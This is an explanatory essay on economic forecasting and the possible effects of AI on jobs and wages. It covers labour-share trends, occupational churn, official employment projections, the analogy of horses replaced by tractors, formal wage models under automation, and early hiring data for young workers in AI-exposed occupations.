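According to *Continuities and Discontinuities in Economic Forecasting* (Sinclair, 2020), forecasting methods have changed but recession forecasts have not improved, so planners should expect downturns to surprise them. Forecasters can still avoid repeating the same mistake for years afterwards.

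Eklund and colleagues tested whether monitoring for breaks improves forecasts. Once forecast errors passed a set limit, they waited for some new data, then gradually shifted weight from a model fitted to the whole history to one fitted only to data since the break. In simulations and on many British and American series, this improved forecasts only slightly. They preferred methods that always give less weight to old data and so don't need to detect a break. One such method makes a forecast from the last few years of data and others from progressively longer periods, then averages them. It was the best method in some cases, and it lost little accuracy when there was no break.

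Another method is to add the latest error to the next forecast. Suppose a model predicts growth of 3 percent and the economy shrinks by 1 percent, an error of minus 4 points. If the model predicts 3 percent again, the forecaster publishes minus 1 percent. That forecast is right if growth has shifted to a lower level, but 4 points too low if the bad figure was a one-off.

Economists tested such corrections on Britain's 2008 recession. They fitted several models to output growth from 1958 to 2007 and forecast each quarter from the start of 2008 to the middle of 2011. The models that had fitted the earlier data best made some of the largest errors, because they kept predicting a return to the old growth rate. Adding the latest error to the next forecast prevented repeated failures. So did using the same estimates to predict changes in growth rather than its level, which turned one of the worst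 models into one of the best. These corrections widened the margin of error. The test also used figures published in 2011, which were more accurate than those available to forecasters in 2008.

The corrections did not improve forecasts of unemployment over roughly the same period, and in 2010 they made them worse. British output fell by about 6 percent, but unemployment rose only from 5.5 to about 8 percent, too small a rise to count as a shift by the standards of its own history. The adaptive methods forecast better in 1944–49 and 1975–80, when unemployment did shift. A forecaster in 2008 had to choose a method for each series without knowing which would shift.

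These methods apply to forecasts of the next quarter or year. A horse breeder who used them in 1921 would soon have stopped expecting 1920 prices, but would have learned nothing about whether farmers would still want horses in 1940.

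## Which labor-market regularities are forecasters extrapolating?

Most ten-year forecasts of jobs and pay assume that four patterns will continue: workers receive a roughly constant share of national income, wages rise with productivity, a stable share of adults has work, and people whose jobs disappear find new kinds of work. None has held as steadily as people tend to think. Workers' share of income and the share of adults in work both began to fall soon after 2000, long before AI could have been the cause.

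### The labor share

In 1939 John Maynard Keynes called the stability of labor's share of income in Britain and the United States one of the "best-established" facts in economic statistics. He also called it "a bit of a miracle" because no explanation fully satisfied him. Nicholas Kaldor, a Cambridge economist, wrote in 1957 that the shares of wages and profits in both countries had been remarkably constant since the second half of the nineteenth century. He later listed this among the basic facts that a theory of economic growth should explain.

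The usual explanation today for labor's constant share of income is that when machines get cheaper, firms buy just enough more of them to keep spending the same share on machines. Take a firm that spends $40 of every $100 on machines and $60 on wages. If the price of machines halves and the firm buys twice as many, it still spends $40 on them, and workers still get $60. If it buys three times as many because machines can now do some of the workers' jobs, machines take $60 and workers get $40. Labor's share stays constant only if the firm buys twice as many, and nothing guarantees that it will.

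The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has measured labor's share of income since 1947 for businesses outside farming. The share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). BLS's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a record low. Commerce Department figures go back to 1929, and 2026 is on track to be the only year in them when workers got less than half of all income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The 52.8 and 49.6 percent figures aren't comparable, because the Commerce Department also counts income outside business, such as the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves.

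The size of the fall in labor's share of income is less certain than its direction, because a shop owner's income is partly pay and partly profit, and statisticians have to guess the split. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin estimated in 2013 that the way statisticians did this accounted for about a third of the decline up to then. Even so, forecasters now have to choose between extrapolating the plateau, which lasted more than fifty years, and the decline, which has lasted twenty-five.

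### Do wages follow productivity?

If the labor share is constant, wages have to follow productivity, because of simple accounting:

real hourly pay = labor share × output per hour

Real pay here means pay measured against the prices of what firms sell. If output per hour rises by 2 percent and the labor share stays the same, real pay also rises by 2 percent. The share fell from between 60 and 65 percent in 2001 to 52.8 percent in 2026, so real pay grew about 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than productivity. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the latest yearly gain, and at that rate a gap of this size would equal between a quarter and two-fifths of the gain.

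The formula describes average pay, which has grown faster than the typical worker's pay in recent decades because the highest earners' pay grew fastest. Pay has also lagged behind productivity for long periods in the past, as in eighteenth-century England.

Economists expect pay to follow productivity because employers compete for workers, which pushes pay toward the value of what one more worker would add. Productivity statistics instead measure average output per worker. If robots let a warehouse with fifty workers ship twice as much, average output doubles, but the owner may have less use for a fifty-first worker than before. Pay keeps up only if new machines also raise what an additional worker can add.

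### The share of adults in work

In the 1960s a presidential commission on automation recommended a guaranteed minimum income to support American workers through an expected wave of job losses. Deming, Ong and Summers point out in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024) that those losses never came, and that a substantially larger share of Americans works now than in 1964.

The share of people aged 16 and over who have jobs is the best measured of the four patterns, because the government's monthly survey of households has tracked it since the 1940s, but it is also the least constant. It was about 56 percent in 1964, 64 percent in 2000 and 60 percent in 2024. It rose because more women took paid work, which outweighed a long decline among men. Participation of men aged 25 to 54 fell from about 97 percent in the mid-1950s to about 89 percent in 2024. The economist Dean Baker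 notes that participation of women of the same age has hardly grown for a quarter of a century. Population aging explains part of the fall in the overall share since 2000.

People without other income have to find work, so those who lose a job look for another and accept lower pay if necessary. Governments and central banks also try to raise spending when unemployment is high. These responses return people to work only while each person can do something worth at least the cost of employing them at pay they can live on.

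### New kinds of work

About 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940, according to *New Frontiers* (2024) by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller. They compared the job titles that census officials recorded in each decade and linked them to patents. Employment grows in occupations where inventions make workers more productive and widen what they do, and shrinks where inventions automate tasks. Between 1940 and 1980, automation mostly hit factory jobs while other inventions helped office clerks, so work moved from factories to offices. Since 1980, automation has cut demand for workers more strongly than before, but the inventions that help workers have not raised demand any more strongly than they used to.

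New work appears partly because an invention needs people to run it, as electricity needed electrical engineers. It also appears because cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on other things, especially education and health care. In both cases, people must be able to do the new tasks better or more cheaply than machines.

The census figures count jobs but don't follow individual workers. When a mine closes and a software company opens, the totals can look healthy even if no miner gets a software job. The record is therefore much stronger evidence that the economy creates new jobs than that displaced workers get them. Some new job titles are also just new names for old jobs, which Deming and colleagues suspect explains part of the growth in managers.

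### 140 years of occupational change

Deming and colleagues compare periods using a measure they call churn. They sort workers into about 20 occupational groups, find how much each group's share of employment changed over a decade, and add up the changes, counting decreases as positive. Sales jobs went from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment between 2012 and 2022, which adds 1.7 points. Business occupations went from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, which adds 1.4. Each shift counts twice, as one group's loss and another's gain, so a churn of 10 points means a net move of 5 percent of jobs between groups.

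The most disruptive period was 1940 to 1970. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, and transportation's fell from 15 to 8 percent as people and freight moved from railroads to roads. Clerical and professional jobs grew rapidly. The years from 1880 to 1900 also had more churn than any decade of the computer age, though the 1890 figures are missing, so Deming and colleagues had to measure the two decades together. They found the least churn between 1990 and 2017.

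Deming and colleagues explain the calm mainly by the size of the earlier upheavals. In 1880 more than 40 percent of workers farmed, and by 1970 about 3 percent did. A group with 40 percent of jobs that loses a fifth of its share adds 8 points to churn, while a group with 3 percent adds 0.6. After 1970 no shrinking group was as large as farming had been, so even fast change within an occupation added less to total churn. Blue-collar jobs fell from about 40 percent of employment in 1960 to 20 percent in 2010, but that decline took half a century.

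People have confidently predicted both disruption and calm in the labor market. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that computers could soon replace nearly half of American jobs, but the 2010s were one of the calmest decades since 1880. *False Alarmism*, published in May 2017 by the technology think tank ITIF, also found churn at a historic low and advised readers to stop worrying. Deming and colleagues date the end of the calm to the same year.

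Churn was higher from 2010 to 2022 than in any period since the 1970s, although from 2010 to 2019 it had been lower than in almost every decade since the 1880s. Some of the jump comes from measuring a longer period, and some from the pandemic. But retail sales jobs were already declining before 2020. They fell from 7.5 to 5.7 percent of employment between 2013 and 2023, while online shopping created jobs for delivery drivers and warehouse workers. Deming and colleagues leave open whether the faster change will last.

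### What the official projections assume

BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) shows the United States adding 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, a rise of 3.5 percent, compared with 10.9 percent over the previous decade. BLS calculates total employment from the number of people it expects to want work, minus a small number who are between jobs, so AI did not cause this slowdown. The technical note to *Employment Projections* explains that faster productivity growth, if uniform across industries, would raise output and leave employment unchanged. Because BLS assumes full employment, its projections can't reveal a shortage of work.

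BLS also assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. If it advanced much faster, the methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results", according to the note. BLS projects less change in the distribution of jobs than the recent past would suggest. The middle column below comes from the figures of Deming and colleagues, and the last shows the change in each group's share of all jobs that the BLS projections imply.

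| Occupations | Change in share of jobs, 2012–2022 | Implied change in share, 2025–2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | −22% | −7% |
| Sales | −15% | −5% |
| Business and financial | +32% | +2% |

The two sources count workers differently, but that can't explain gaps this wide. BLS projects a return to calmer conditions in all three groups.

BLS adjusts its projections for a new technology only when it finds convincing evidence, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) gives two examples. In the early 2000s, when digital cameras were about to replace film, BLS projected that photo-processing jobs would fall 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014, although the historical data showed no decline. They fell 67 percent. In the 2010s BLS made no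 adjustment for self-driving trucks, and the number of heavy-truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. BLS judged the direction correctly both times but badly underestimated the fall in photo-processing jobs.

Other official forecasts extend the past in the same way. Baker reports that the Congressional Budget Office expected productivity to grow by an average of 1.6 percent a year over the coming decade, less than its latest annual increase.

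### Forecasts of a break

AI researchers have given very different dates for full automation depending on the question. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation could be fully automated only by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't worked out what their view of AI implied for jobs. Their answers also predate today's far more capable models.

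In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. Kapoor and Narayanan had already written in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that in many fields the spread of AI lags decades behind its invention. The history of electric lighting gives them some support, since only 3 percent of American homes had it in 1899, twenty years after Thomas Edison's light bulb. Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote.

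In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects a much earlier break. He predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and then improve so fast that by 2030 it matches the best human experts in every field. Patel changed his mind over about three months, largely because of mathematics, where AI had recently solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He also cites Anthropic's report that its Claude model led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February.

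Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better software alone can start such a rapid acceleration when the supply of computing power is fixed. In a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave that scenario a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he also expects a break, but about ten years later than Patel does.

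### Does AI remain a partial substitute?

These forecasts differ mainly on how long AI will remain a partial substitute for workers, leaving some tasks for people. BLS assumes it will remain one through 2035. Machovec and colleagues projected 5.2 percent more lawyers between 2023 and 2033, partly because lawyers would still have to check what AI writes and advise clients in person. Deming and colleagues expect tasks such as making decisions and settling disagreements between co-workers to become more valuable as AI makes writing and coding cheap. If AI remains a partial substitute, it could take over most tasks while wages and employment kept growing.

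Patel agrees that AI is only a partial substitute today. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He thinks this will change within a few years. Kapoor and colleagues add that employers, regulators and professions may delay substitution by keeping people in a job after AI can do it. Economists also dispute whether people would lose their jobs even if AI could do everything, which depends on comparative advantage.

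The historical record can't settle this disagreement. Steam power, electricity and computers each took over some tasks and left others, so 140 years of data contain no example of a machine that could do nearly all human work. The forecasts in Castle and colleagues' simulation missed the break for the same reason.

The dates matter because high school students and career counselors use the BLS projections to choose occupations. If Erdil's median date is right, the projections could be accurate through 2035, and a student who starts work that year would be only five years into a career when AI could do all of the work.

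## Could human labor go the way of the horse?

The economist Wassily Leontief thought it could. In a 1983 chapter, reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), he compared computers to the tractors that first reduced the role of horses in farming and then ended it. People often quote him as writing that humans could go the way of horses, but Edwards (2026), in *Humans could go the way of horses*, notes that this quotation shortens the passage.

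Leontief had already used horses to show how output per worker can mislead. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he divides the harvest by the number of horses. As tractors replaced horses, this measure of a horse's "productivity" rose because fewer horses remained, while a horse's value to the farmer fell. Output per worker can also rise because machines have replaced workers.

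Leontief published his forecast in Scientific American's *The Distribution of Work and Income* in September 1982. He thought unemployment was rising from one business cycle to the next, and expected computers to take over simple mental tasks and then harder ones. US unemployment passed 10 percent that month, but Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) points out that it later fell to 5.5 percent or lower in several periods. Real pay for the typical worker grew slowly, and wages became more unequal.

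Leontief thought job figures looked healthy because people were spending more on services, which created jobs and hid the losses to computers. He expected this to slow once services made up most of the economy. Unemployment still has not risen in the way he feared, so his forecast was wrong about the following decades. But computers in those decades could do only part of people's work, so that period does not show what happens when machines can do all of it.

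### What the argument requires

For people to follow horses, three things have to happen:

1. Machines can do every task that people do, cheaply enough for employers to use them.
2. What a worker adds to output becomes worth less than the worker's upkeep.
3. No new tasks appear that need people.

Many current forecasts don't assume even the first. Edwards reports that Goldman Sachs analysts think AI could automate 25 percent of work hours, leaving three-quarters to people, and that unemployment will rise by about 0.6 percentage points at its peak.

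New tasks kept appearing in the past partly because machines needed someone to control them. In *What would "peak human" look like?*, Delong argues that this need for human brains more than made up for the muscle power that machines replaced, and that AI may remove that need. In the talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek argues that no economic law makes technology create jobs, and that it did so while the supply of human labor limited output.

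Pay, employment and labor's share of income can also move in different directions. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units of output and earn 0.6 each. Later, machines raise output to 1,000, and only 50 people work, earning 2.4 each. Employment has halved and the labor share has fallen from 60 to 12 percent, but pay has quadrupled. Horses disappeared from farms because their work became worth less than their keep, and falling employment or a falling labor share does not show that the same is happening to workers.

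Workers can delay replacement by accepting less pay. Leontief compared this to cutting a horse's oats to put off buying a tractor. It works only for a while, because machines keep improving and workers need a minimum income to live on.

### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

A common reply to Leontief is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning that they give up less of other output to do it than a machine would. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) rightly call it "nonsensical" to suppose that machines could have a comparative advantage in everything, since having one in some tasks means lacking it in others. They conclude that most workers will still have useful tasks to do, though some may need income support.

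The same reasoning applies to a horse and a tractor. A ton-mile is one ton moved one mile.

| | Acres plowed in a day | Ton-miles hauled in a day | Hauling given up per acre plowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Tractor | 5 | 50 | 10 |

The tractor is better at both plowing and hauling, but the horse has a comparative advantage in plowing. Suppose a farmer has one of each, needs to plow three acres a day, and uses any spare time to haul for pay. Without the horse, the tractor plows for three-fifths of the day and then hauls 20 ton-miles. If the horse plows one acre, the tractor has time to haul 30 ton-miles. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles by plowing, twice what it could haul itself.

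Suppose a horse costs 60 cents a day to keep and hauls 10 ton-miles a day. At 10 cents a ton-mile, it earns a dollar a day and is worth keeping. If more tractors arrive and the price of hauling falls to 5 cents, the horse earns only 50 cents, and the farmer gets rid of it. It still has its comparative advantage, because the figures in the table haven't changed. Comparative advantage identifies the job that suits the horse best, but that job may not earn enough to cover the cost of keeping it.

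A better tractor can make the horse more useful. If a new model hauls 100 ton-miles a day but still plows only five acres, each acre the horse plows frees the tractor to haul 20 ton-miles instead of 10. The horse gains if the price of hauling falls by less than half, and loses if it falls by more. Tabarrok (2025) makes the same point about people in *What About The Horses?*. People working alongside AIs that are much better at some tasks than others would produce more, but the price of what they produce could fall faster than their output rises.

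Upkeep matters as much as earnings. Tractors made feed cheaper, but a horse also needed a stable, land and some of the farmer's time, and the cost of these did not fall as fast as the cost of hauling.

### What happens to wages when machines can do everything

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. In the model, production requires all of a large number of tasks, which are ranked by how much computing a machine needs to do them. The share of tasks that machines can do rises over time, and in an automated task, one unit of machinery does the work of one person.

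Let K be the number of units of machinery, L the number of workers and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. Workers are scarce as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

They then do only the tasks that machines can't, and earn more than a unit of machinery does. Once Φ passes this limit, there are too few of those tasks to occupy everyone, and some workers compete directly with machines. Output becomes

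Y = A·(K + L)

where A is what one unit of either adds. A worker then earns exactly what a unit of machinery earns.

The table applies their formulas to one of their examples, with ten units of machinery per worker and tasks that are poor substitutes for each other. Without any machines, output and the wage are both 100.

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100% |
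| 50% | 238 | 238 | 100% |
| 80% | 730 | 662 | 91% |
| 85% | 955 | 603 | 63% |
| 88% | 1,065 | 341 | 32% |
| 90% | 1,097 | 159 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 1,100 | 100 | 9% |

Automation raises wages until machines can do about 82 percent of tasks, because the tasks left to people become more valuable as machines do more. Wages then fall by about 85 percent, even though 9 percent of tasks still require people. Output keeps growing throughout.

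The table keeps the number of machines fixed. In practice people would build more, which would delay the fall. With 100 units per worker, workers would stay scarce until machines could do 99 percent of tasks. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation, and the outcome depends on whether some tasks always remain for people.

If some tasks always remain for people, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds. With the values Korinek and Suh chose for illustration, wages eventually grow by 2 percent a year if machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and by 18 percent a year if machines take over 9 percent. If automation is faster than that, investment can't keep up and wage growth slows. If machines take over more than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages fall to the return on machines.

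If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse no matter how much people save and invest. When Korinek and Suh simulated full automation within 20 years, wages rose slightly and then collapsed before the 20 years were up. With full automation in five years, they collapsed after about three. In a simulation where a burst of automation left some hard tasks to people, wages collapsed but began to recover around the ninth year, once there were enough machines to make workers scarce again.

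Korinek and Suh assume that a machine is as good as a worker at every automated task. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, drops that assumption, so that replacing a therapist may take far more computing than replacing a clerk. If growth depends on every kind of work, output ends up as

Y = A·(Q + H)

where Q is the computing available, H is the computing it would take to do everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Each worker earns A times the computing needed to replace that worker in the task that is hardest for machines.

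Specialization doesn't change this. If people did all the therapy and machines did everything else, other output would grow while therapy did not, and using some machines for therapy would soon be worthwhile. Once machines do both kinds of work, their productivity at each sets the relative price. In the farm example, an acre of plowing is worth 10 ton-miles because a tractor could haul that much instead of plowing the acre, and adding more tractors doesn't change the ratio. Tabarrok argues that people are safer than horses because AIs' advantage over people will vary by task. In Restrepo's model it does vary, and wages still settle at the cost of the computing that could replace workers.

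The labor share is H/(Q + H). If computing can do as much work as people can, workers get half of all income. If it can do ten times as much, they get 9 percent, and if it can do a hundred times as much, they get 1 percent. The wage stays the same because each worker still saves the same amount of computing. If AI also does scientific research, technology keeps improving and wages rise, but the labor share still goes to zero.

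Restrepo also shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before computing, because some of them could always set up on their own and work the old way rather than accept less. The table is consistent with both this result and Korinek and Suh's, since wages rise from 100 to more than 650 and then fall back to 100. Workers today have already gained from machines, so Restrepo's result doesn't rule out a large fall from current pay. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) similarly object that the move from today's partial automation to full automation may not benefit workers.

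### What if land and minerals are scarce?

Restrepo's guarantee also assumes that labor and computing are the only scarce resources. Workers who set up on their own would need land, energy and materials, and would have to outbid companies that use AI. Horses faced a similar problem. A farm that used horses needed as much land for its crops as one with tractors, plus land for feed, and the farm with tractors could pay more for land.

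In Korinek and Suh's slow scenario, people always keep some tasks and wages rise forever. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that receives 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines.

Restrepo replies that AI would also expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents together would still rise. But rents go to landowners, so a worker who owns nothing could become poorer. Whether wages fall below the cost of living therefore depends largely on how the prices of housing, food and energy change as machines multiply.

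### Can people use tools that horses couldn't?

Tabarrok points out that farmers still earn a good living although food has become much cheaper, because machinery lets each of them grow far more. Horses couldn't operate the machinery. He expects AI to produce many more tools that let people do more.

Horses benefited from new technology for a long time, as when canals let them move heavier loads. That ended when engines could replace them entirely. Human workers face the same risk if investors can choose between a truck that needs a driver and one that doesn't.

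Tabarrok also claims that engines were better than horses by about the same factor at every job, which left horses nothing to specialize in. The evidence on early tractors contradicts this, because they could plow but couldn't weed a growing crop. Corn farmers kept their horses until better tractors could do both.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, treats AIs as additional workers. A simple version, with shares invented for this example, gives 60 percent of income to labor, 30 percent to equipment and 10 percent to land. The wage is then proportional to

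equipment^0.3 · land^0.1 / workers^0.4

If AIs raise the number of workers tenfold and nothing else changes, wages fall to 40 percent of their old level. If equipment also grows tenfold, wages recover only to 79 percent, because the amount of land stays the same. Better technology would have to raise productivity by 26 percent to bring them back to their old level. If workers and equipment both grew a thousandfold, productivity would have to double.

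Those increases are not large by historical standards, so Tabarrok's optimism is reasonable if land's share stays this low. Barnett agrees that innovation could more than make up for the loss. But if land's share were 30 percent instead of 10, with equipment still at 30 percent, the thousandfold case would require productivity to rise eightfold.

### Does it matter that people own the machines?

Unlike horses, which received none of the profits from tractors, people own AI companies, directly or through pension funds. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect living standards to rise sharply even as wages collapse, because wages are only one source of income.

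Leontief's example was a prosperous farming family in Iowa. In the 1930s the family worked 75 or 80 hours a week, and most of their income was in effect a wage. By 1982 their labor, valued at the going hourly rate, was worth no more than before and perhaps less, but they lived much better because they owned the machinery. *Automation and Job Loss* points out that the example leaves out the people who left farming. Farming's share of American workers fell by about nine-tenths over those fifty years, from 25–30 percent to 2–3 percent.

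Ownership therefore helps people who own enough. Delong asks what would happen to people without property if their work were no longer worth their upkeep. The economist Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), expects the future to be extremely unequal if labor's share of income falls close to zero.

### Will buyers still want people?

Owners of AI could also spend their income on human work. People may want a human musician even if a robot plays just as well. Trammell shows how strong this effect could be with a formula for how much satisfaction people get from machine-made goods, K, and human services, L:

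satisfaction = 10·(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods matter up to ten times as much. But the supply of human services is limited, while machines can make more and more goods, each adding less satisfaction than the last. If prices follow the satisfaction that one more unit adds, and L stays at 1, the share of spending that goes to people is:

| Machine-made goods | Share of spending on human services |
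|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Trammell doesn't think people will end up spending nearly everything on work done by other people, because machines will also invent new goods. A thousand years ago, someone in Mongolia could have argued that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people invented cars and phones. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50 percent of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20 percent today, mostly because of new drinks. If the most satisfaction people can get from machine-made goods grows as fast as the number of those goods, the share of spending on work done by people falls toward zero.

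Human services also take up time. People might skip a concert, even a free one, if a machine offered a better evening.

Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, thinks the demand for human labor is very unlikely to disappear. It would disappear only if no purchase involved a person at any stage, from design to delivery. If 15 percent of spending still went to things like elder care, surgery and live performance, and human labor made up 30 percent of their cost, the labor share would be at least 4.5 percent (0.15 × 0.30).

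Albrecht and Trammell disagree less than they seem to. Trammell accepts that the labor share might settle at a low level, such as under 5 percent, but thinks the consequences would be much the same as if it fell to zero. Average pay, however, depends on output as well as labor's share. If that share fell from today's 52.8 percent of business output to 4.5 percent, output per worker would have to grow about twelvefold to keep average pay the same. That would take about 125 years at 2 percent annual growth, or 15 years at the 18 percent that Korinek and Suh's model reaches after full automation. Even then, a few famous performers might receive much of the 4.5 percent, leaving less for other workers.

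Albrecht's best evidence is that people have spent more on services as they got richer. In 1929 most consumer spending went on goods, and today about two-thirds goes on services. But for most of that time only people could provide services such as haircuts and nursing, so we can learn little from the shift about whether buyers wanted a human to provide them. Albrecht also cites a more direct test, an experiment in which making an artwork exclusive raised its value by 44 percent if a person had made it and by 21 percent if AI had. This supports the idea that demand for some human work will last, but art is probably where buyers care most about who made it.

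### What can voters change?

Leontief himself thought voting was an important difference between people and horses. "Human beings are not horses; they can reason", he wrote in 1979, and added that they can also vote. Four years later he joked that if horses had been able to vote, Congress could have kept 20 million of them in pasture by declaring it necessary for national defense.

He seriously proposed sharing the remaining work through shorter weeks, longer schooling and earlier retirement, and topping up wages with public payments. He opposed raising hourly wages to make up for the shorter hours because that would give employers a reason to replace workers sooner. Under his plan, voters would protect people's incomes without trying to raise the market value of their labor.

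Voters could also protect the value of labor by reserving some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing after machines can do everything if society reserves enough jobs, such as those of judges and priests. Slowing automation can also raise wages, but society gives up more output as time passes.

These policies depend on voters keeping their political power. Thompson and colleagues warn that great inequality between workers and AI owners could give the owners overwhelming political power. Voters could probably secure public payments more easily before that happened, while employers still needed their work.

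## What do the early indicators in the labor market show now?

Horse prices and births had been falling for years before the number of working horses began to fall in the 1920s. If AI were to end demand for some kinds of human work in a similar way, the signs should appear in a similar order. In late 2026, employers are hiring fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to AI, while total employment and unemployment show no unusual disruption. Economists disagree about how much of the drop in hiring is due to AI.

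### Matching the horse figures to labor statistics

Each of the main signals in the horse market has a rough counterpart in the labor market. Economists call an occupation "exposed" if AI could do a large share of its tasks or speed them up.

| Horse market | Labor market | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Foals born in a year | New entrants hired in a year | Payroll records, job postings |
| Stallion licenses | Enrollment in training | College enrollment by subject |
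| Price of a grown horse | Starting pay in exposed jobs | Payroll records, graduates' earnings |
| Tractors' share of new pulling power | Machines' share of new spending on a task | Employers' budgets, mostly private |
| Horses at work | Total employment | Monthly government surveys |

Hiring adds to the stock of employed workers as foaling added to the stock of horses, but a fall in hiring is more direct evidence of weak demand. Employers know what they need now, whereas breeders had to guess what farmers would want in four years. Enrollment is more like breeding, because students also pay now for income that comes years later.

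Pay is probably a slower signal than the price of horses was. A farmer with a horse to sell had to take what the market offered, so the price could drop within months. Employers rarely cut pay and can more easily leave a job unfilled, so hiring may fall well before pay does.

### Why total employment would move last

Suppose a country has 100,000 bookkeepers. Each year a tenth of them leave the occupation, and employers hire 10,000 to replace them. If employers cut hiring to 8,000 a year, the number of bookkeepers falls by only 2 percent in the first year, without any layoffs, and by 8 percent in total after five years. It would eventually level off at about 80,000, but someone tracking only the number of bookkeepers would take a long time to see that.

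The official unemployment rate responds even more slowly because it counts only people who have no job and have recently looked for one. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as employed, and one who goes back to school or stops looking isn't in the labor force. Unemployment rises only when people can't find other work or when firms begin to lay off workers.

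### Young workers in payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. It follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). The same calculation gave 15 percent with data up to July 2025. The headline figure in the paper's first version was 13 percent, but it came from a different method, so comparing it with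 19 percent exaggerates how much the gap has grown.

Employment of experienced workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations.

The gap comes from hiring. Since 2022, employers have hired and lost fewer workers in all age groups. Young workers in the most exposed jobs left or lost their positions no more often than those in the least exposed jobs, but the two groups' hiring rates diverged. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the 1.9 percent fall in their overall employment lowered total employment by less than 0.2 percent. Total employment in the sample rose by 6 percent.

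Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not find the same gap in real starting pay, which has no clear relation to AI exposure among newly hired young people. Their data cover only base salaries, so they would miss any drop in bonuses or stock awards, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In the ADP records, employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 13.2 percentage points relative to the least exposed group between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, it fell by 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Government payroll data analyzed by Lee Tucker show a similar pattern by age and industry, so the direction is probably right, but the relative decline nationwide could be much smaller than 19 percent.

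### Vacancies and the missing office jobs

Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that retrains workers. The report finds that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path. It attributes the gap to people employers never hired, rather than to layoffs.

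This number assumes that the office workforce would have kept following its pre-pandemic growth trend for seven years. The same report also finds, without extending any trend, that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. These figures don't show what caused the decline, and the researchers name higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as other possible causes.

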